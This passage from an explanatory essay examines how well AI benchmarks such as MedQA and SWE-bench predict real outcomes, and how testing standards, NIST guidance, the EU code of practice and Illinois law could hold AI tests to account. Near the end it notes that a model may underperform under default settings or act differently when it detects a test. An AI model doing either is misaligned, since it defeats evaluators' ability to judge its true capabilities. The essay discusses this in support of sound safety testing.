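They tried this with MedQA, a benchmark of American licensing questions. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, they searched a large hospital's records for ten cases in which a doctor's notes gave the same drug or diagnosis as part of the plan. They then tested models on both the questions and the cases. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three, on the assumption that every question counts equally.

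| Model | MedQA | Hospital cases, all | Hospital cases, matching question right | Hospital cases, matching question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

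Alaa and colleagues describe the correlation between MedQA scores and scores on the hospital cases as modest, but across these seven models it is about −0.06. Llama 3 came second to last on MedQA and first on the hospital cases. Seven models are too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation in either direction, and GPT-4's low score is hard to interpret because the model often gave no answer to the hospital notes.

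Answers to individual questions look more useful than total scores. For four of the models, the figure in the fourth column is at least 27 percentage points higher than in the last, so a right answer on MedQA makes a large difference. Alaa and colleagues conclude that a right answer adds little, but they compare the fourth column with the third. The third column includes the cases in the fourth, so that comparison understates the difference. MedQA may therefore be a fair guide to which conditions a given model can handle, even though it failed to show which model was best.

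The hospital cases are an imperfect standard too. Two patients with the same diagnosis can differ greatly, and the method treats the doctor's decision as correct. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that matching cases by the answer may not be the best way to find similar ones.

### Members of the public using a model

A model that reads hospital notes well may still fail to help someone at home who doesn't know which symptoms matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student's sudden severe headache. They had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each scenario,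 and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who could use anything they normally would and mostly searched the internet. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Named one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
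| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models they were using. In all three groups that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of final answers included a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right action. The control group gave the right action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

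The table shows where some of the loss occurred. Participants often left out information, and in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message described only part of the problem. When a model mentioned a relevant condition, many participants didn't include it in their answer, partly because the models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average and only 34% of these were relevant. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

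To see whether a benchmark could have predicted this, Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did on the matching scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenarios. Replacing the participants with AI-simulated patients didn't predict the results much better. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their success on a given scenario was unrelated to that of real people.

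The trial is strong evidence that a high MedQA score doesn't guarantee good results for users. It compared only three models, too few to show whether higher-scoring models help users more. The models were also from 2024, and the participants were acting out an illness. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher MedQA score wouldn't be evidence of that, because MedQA doesn't test it.

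### Code that passes its tests

Maintainers of software projects decide whether to accept code. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, used their decisions to check SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes that five AI models wrote for 95 of its 500 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written the code.

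The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose fixes the maintainers accepted on 34% of tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score, and the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some rejected fixes were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but others didn't solve the problem or broke other code.

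The size of the gap is uncertain because maintainers reviewed only 47 human fixes. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could be from about 55% to 81%, which would make the gap roughly 16 to 30 points. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. OpenAI points out that tests written for one particular change can be too strict, which would make this assumption unfair to the models. But when METR had maintainers review some failed fixes, they found a wrongly rejected one on only one of 27 tasks.

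The models had a single attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems and doesn't object to using the benchmark to compare models. Its study includes only five models, four of them from Anthropic, so it can't show whether the benchmark ranks models as maintainers would. It does show that anyone who takes a score of 60% to mean that a model resolves 60% of real issues will expect too much. Even if scores matched maintainers' decisions perfectly on these tasks, they might not predict performance on a company's private code, because the benchmark, according to Epoch AI, mainly tests simple bug fixes in a few well-known projects.

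### Predicting success on unseen items

The best results for prediction come from work that replaces the overall score with a description of each item. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for what an item demands, including logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and length. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

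A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it has about a 50% chance of success. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a small DeepSeek model with abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It gets 90.5% of GSM8K right, where a typical problem demands only level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. It gets 13.3% on a set of hard Olympiad problems, where the demands are around 4 and 5. Both benchmarks are described as tests of mathematical reasoning, so the two scores seem contradictory without the demand ratings.

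Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using each item's demand ratings and how easy it was to guess. They compared these predictors with a language model they trained to predict success from the question's text. The table gives the AUC, the measure of prediction that Desai and colleagues used. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Items to predict | Demand ratings | Text of the question | Model's average score |
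|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The average score gets 0.50 because it gives every item the same probability, so it is an easy baseline to beat. The text-based predictor is the fairer comparison. On familiar tasks it does as well as the predictor based on demand ratings, but it loses more accuracy on new benchmarks. The demand ratings also don't depend on which other models took the test, so they avoid some of the calibration problems of item response theory.

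The AUC for predicting GPT-4o's performance fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for o1, which reasons at length before answering, it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker prediction to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the best models. This weakness matters more now because today's models are far stronger than o1.

A company could use such predictions to send each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly, or to a person if every model is likely to fail. But the predictions cover success on benchmark items, not results at work. In the medical trial, the ratings might have predicted how well the models did alone, but they include no scale for whether a worried user will leave out a symptom.

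### Replacing tests with field trials and work samples

If benchmark scores predict so unevenly, evaluators could use work samples instead of benchmarks, giving a model a real job and judging whether the result is good enough. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents do projects that freelancers had done for pay, such as product design and data analysis. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that a panel of 40 judges considered only 2.5% of the best agent's work acceptable to a reasonable client. By mid-2026 the top score was 4.17%, according to HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*.

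Such a test needs less extrapolation than an exam, but the result depends heavily on the standard for acceptable work. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study of 41 models on tasks from many professions, in which most of the output met a minimum standard but needed a person to improve it. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects, Claude Fable 5 scored highest when evaluators counted the separate criteria met. It met every criterion on just 3% of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. That is about three tasks, too few to rank models by the stricter rule. An employer who can correct small mistakes would care more about the number of criteria met, while one who wants to leave the model unsupervised would care more about the number of tasks that met them all.

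Work samples also leave out parts of a job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, review three benchmarks of this kind, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that a model could take over a whole profession.

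A field trial can include the rest of the job, and it needn't be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, about £3,000 in all, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time. Delay was a bigger problem, because they finished collecting data in October 2024 and published in February 2026, after developers had released much stronger models. They used invented scenarios because a trial with real patients would take longer and could put people at risk.

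Trials also need to be large if the errors that matter are rare. A trial would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in dangerous advice from 1% of cases to 0.5%.

The outcome can be unreliable as well, as METR found when maintainers turned down a third of the code that their own projects had accepted. An unreliable outcome makes any benchmark look like a worse predictor than it is. The observed correlation is roughly

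r_true × √(R_b R_o),

where R_b and R_o are the reliabilities of the benchmark and the outcome. If the true correlation is 0.7, the benchmark has a reliability of 0.95 and the outcome one of 0.5, researchers will observe about 0.48. *Beyond Benchmarks* recommends practical and interactive assessments for medical AI, partly because contamination is less of a threat when there is no fixed answer to memorise, but adds that evaluators should report how well their raters agree.

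Alaa and colleagues doubt that trials can replace benchmarks, since most researchers can't install a model in a hospital. They propose that hospitals test public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the results, so that patient data never leaves the hospital. Developers could then choose the benchmarks that had best predicted performance in hospitals like those they want to sell to. The College Board uses grades in a similar way, to check the SAT rather than replace it. A hospital could use a benchmark to cut a list of twenty models to three, then run a trial on those. It would first need evidence, from models fairly similar to the current ones, that selecting by that benchmark rarely eliminates the best model.

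## Who could hold AI benchmarks to testing standards

A hospital can ask whether a benchmark predicts good care, but the benchmark's maker has no duty to find out. Even makers of human tests have fewer legal duties than their thorough methods might suggest, and much of the pressure on them comes through the states and employers that use their tests.

### What binds human testing

According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, the governing bodies of the three associations approved the *Standards* as best practice for their own members, but they are not law. Camara (2014), in *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, notes that they didn't originate in any law, court ruling or regulator's request. Courts, including the US Supreme Court, have since cited them, and nearly all state testing programmes refer to them.

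Federal law makes some of this custom mandatory for state school tests. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015 requires states that take federal money for schools in poor areas to test their pupils. States may use the tests only for purposes for which they are valid and reliable, in line with nationally recognised testing standards. The US Department of Education has outside experts review the evidence, much of which states submit in technical manuals. For other tests, publishing a manual is mostly custom.

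Employment law works through lawsuits. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required passing scores on two general tests for all but its lowest-paid jobs. The tests excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate than white ones, and the company hadn't shown that they had anything to do with the work. In *Albemarle Paper v. Moody* (1975), the Court found the employer's validation study inadequate. The study relied on vague rankings by supervisors, and the workers they ranked were experienced and white, while the people taking the tests were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white. Congress wrote the rule from *Griggs* into statute in 1991. The rule applies only when a test disadvantages a protected group, so it doesn't prohibit a useless test that excludes all groups equally.

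The binding rules therefore apply mainly to the states and employers that use tests. Test makers supply validity evidence largely because these customers need it. Few buyers of AI systems face similar pressure to ask for it.

### What exists for AI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published draft guidance on running benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the guidance recommends that evaluators write down what they want to measure, state whether a benchmark measures it directly or by proxy, report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the test.

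Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft should make repeated runs a basic requirement, rather than treating them mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The university's researchers examined 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs and found that accuracy had risen steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but that models had become only slightly better at behaving consistently, coping with reworded instructions and recognising when they were likely to fail.

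A second NIST publication, AI 800-3, is closer to psychometrics. According to NIST's *New Report*, AI 800-3 separates benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a benchmark's own items, from generalised accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. In the earlier example, a model always solves 60% of a pool of items and has an even chance on each of the rest. After ten runs on 200 items, the standard error is 0.7 points for benchmark accuracy and 1.9 for generalised accuracy. The second is larger because it includes the uncertainty from which items the makers happened to choose. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark without good evidence that they would differ on similar questions.

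NIST's researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. Like the Rasch model, it estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. On a subset of GPQA, these difficulties were only weakly related to the question writers' own ratings. Either language models and people find different questions hard, or the writers judged difficulty badly. Either way, the writers' ratings are a poor substitute for calibration.

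The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, takes a similar approach in HiBayES, its software for fitting hierarchical statistical models to test results. Britain also belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States and the European Union. In July 2026 the network published joint guidance, *Best Practice*, which advises evaluators to define the construct, inspect items where possible, use a power analysis to decide how many items they need, and check AI judges against human ones. It doesn't cover how to build a benchmark or interpret the results, which is much of what an examination body does.

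The network also recommends the British practice of tuning prompts on one set of items and calculating the final score on another. As a rule of thumb, it suggests keeping 20% to 30% of the items for the final score. On a 200-item benchmark, that leaves 40 to 60 items, and a model that scores 80% would have a standard error of 5 to 6 points instead of 2.8. Anyone with a small benchmark therefore has to give up some precision to avoid an inflated score.

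The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring validity evidence. Signing it is optional, because companies can show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. But the Act is binding, and the European Commission can enforce its rules for general-purpose AI from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For tests of systemic risk, the code's safety chapter, reproduced on the same site, sets a standard of "high scientific and technical rigour", which it defines as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

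Internal validity means that results are accurate within the test setting. Companies may show it through large enough samples, statistical power or agreement between annotators, but these are only examples. External validity means that results are a suitable guide to behaviour outside the test. A company may show it by documenting how the test differs from real conditions, which is much weaker evidence than a correlation with real outcomes. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says that signatories must also have independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is comparably safe to an existing one or the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

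The Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the only American AI law that requires outside audits, according to DLA Piper (2026). From 2028, developers of the largest models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports on the company's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the section on safety frameworks. That section requires a company to publish how it assesses dangerous capabilities, but contains nothing about answer keys, item difficulty, margins of error or validity, so a company could pass the audit with a badly built test.

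The audit can cover the quality of tests indirectly, because a company has to follow its own framework and describe how it incorporates national and international standards. If a company promises to report uncertainty as NIST recommends, the auditor can check whether it did, though this also gives companies a reason to promise little.

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, focuses on disclosure. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes the shared format, Every Eval Ever, which records who produced a result, which model they tested, what settings they used and how to interpret the score. The format makes item-level answers optional. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) present a public display that combines these records with information about the benchmarks. The display shows what is missing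 but gives no grades and has no pass mark.

They applied it to more than 100,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where developers and outsiders had both reported a result for the same model and benchmark, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings on average and the developers gave none. The benchmarks were also poorly documented, with a median of three out of 28 fields completed (10.7%). But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching documentation card in the database, so the median partly reflects missing cards, not just what benchmark makers failed to publish.

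| Document | Legal force | Item review | Item calibration | Uncertainty | Validity evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI 800-2 draft | Voluntary | Advice on debugging | No separate practice | Recommended | Recommended |
| NIST, AI 800-3 | Voluntary | Can flag suspect questions | Method offered | Method offered | Statistical validity only |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Voluntary | Recommended where possible | Not covered | Recommended | Recommended |
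| EU code of practice | Optional route to complying with a binding law | Related examples only | Not named | Examples only | Required of signatories |
| Illinois act | Binding | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reuel and colleagues | Voluntary | Disclosure only | Not covered | Not covered | Disclosure only |

### Three ways to organise the checking

A permanent examination body could write, calibrate and guard its own items, as the College Board does. NIST has started something similar on a small scale. Its AI Technology Evaluation, described in a July road map (NIST, 2026), offers voluntary testing on hidden data in a sealed environment. The NIST announcement lists three initial tasks, all in image analysis. An examiner that runs models on its own computers doesn't have to send secret items to developers. But developers may refuse to hand over their most valuable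 models, and a voluntary programme can't require them to.

Such a body needn't cost as much as NAEP. At the prices of ordinary testing programmes, replacing 1,000 items every two years would cost up to $1.5 million a year, excluding computing and permanent staff. Speed is a bigger problem, because models might saturate a test before a slow institution had finished it. Public funding would make the body independent of developers, though it would also let one institution decide for everyone what counts as a dangerous capability. Outsiders found many of the wrong answer keys in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions, so a secret item bank would need independent reviewers with full access.

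Under shared standards with outside audit, developers and benchmark makers would keep building their own tests. This spreads the cost and lets new tests appear quickly, although an annual audit may come after a company has already released several models. Auditors can examine secret items without publishing them. Independence is harder to secure when the company chooses and pays the auditor. The Illinois law forbids financial interests between the two and payments that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report.

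A more basic obstacle is that auditors have no agreed standard for judging the quality of an AI test. They can check that a company reported a margin of error, but it is harder to check whether a biology quiz measures the ability to help build a weapon. The voluntary guidance could eventually provide such a standard. The *Standards* for human testing began as professional recommendations in 1954 and 1955, and courts and regulators later came to rely on them.

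Voluntary release of item data, as in the OpenEval archive, is the cheapest and fastest arrangement. Anyone can then look for faulty items without the developer's permission, and makers of secret benchmarks can take part by releasing the data without the questions. But developers decide which runs to release, and they are less likely to volunteer if they have more to hide. In the data that Reuel and colleagues collected, 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark had results from only one party, so outsiders could seldom compare a developer's figure with an independent one. Conferences and leaderboards could encourage more developers to release item data by accepting only results that come with it.

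Releasing the data is the best place to start because it makes the other two arrangements easier. Auditors could use the data to find suspect items, and an examination body could use them to calibrate new ones. Releasing the data isn't enough for a test that decides whether a company may release a dangerous model, because nobody has to act on problems found in the data.

### Matching the checks to the decision

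Presenting alongside Camara, Lauress Wise, who co-chaired the committee behind the 2014 *Standards*, explained that a test needs more evidence when its use has important consequences for individuals or society. Civil rights groups want NIST to apply the same principle to AI. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organisations ask for stricter standards in areas such as housing, lending, health care and criminal justice. When the alliance tested how language models recommend homes, manual checks found failures that the automated scoring had missed.

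A researcher ranking models could tolerate benchmark errors that a regulator applying a fixed threshold couldn't. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least half the problems in some dangerous field, and one model can solve 53%. A test of 200 sound items would put that model below the threshold about 20% of the time, and a test of 1,000 items about 3% of the time. But if 10% of the answer keys are wrong and the model never matches them, its expected score drops to 47.7%, and a longer test makes the wrong verdict more likely. The same errors might leave a ranking of models unchanged.

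| Step | Quick research benchmark | Test that triggers a safety or legal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A short statement of what the tasks cover | A detailed framework, reviewed by outside experts |
| Item review | A second person checks a sample, plus every item that all models fail | Independent experts check every item and answer key |
| Pilot and calibration | A trial on a few current models | Calibration on many varied models, repeated as models change |
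| Uncertainty | A standard error | Enough items and runs to make errors near the threshold rare |
| Validity | Claims limited to similar tasks | Evidence linking scores to the outcome, and a justified threshold |
| Security | Public items, with a table of each model's answers | Secret items that the developer hasn't seen |
| Outside checks | Readers reanalyse the published data | An auditor with access to the items and full results |

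If a research benchmark had to meet every requirement in the last column, it would be out of date before it was released, and a mistake in it usually does no more harm than wasting some research. The steps in the middle column require so few resources that even a small team has little excuse to skip them.

A safety test must also guard against scores that are too low. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model may not show its full ability under default settings, and may behave differently when it detects a test. Testers therefore need to try different prompts and settings, and to check the model's answers for signs that it refused or misunderstood. For a research ranking, giving every model the same reasonable instructions may be enough.

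Developers and regulators may still use a quick benchmark for serious decisions it wasn't made for, but it would be wasteful to make every researcher prepare for that. The *Standards* and American employment law both make whoever uses a test responsible for validating that use, and the same rule would suit AI. A company that cites a public benchmark as evidence that its model is safe would have to check the items and supply the missing validity evidence itself, or use another test.
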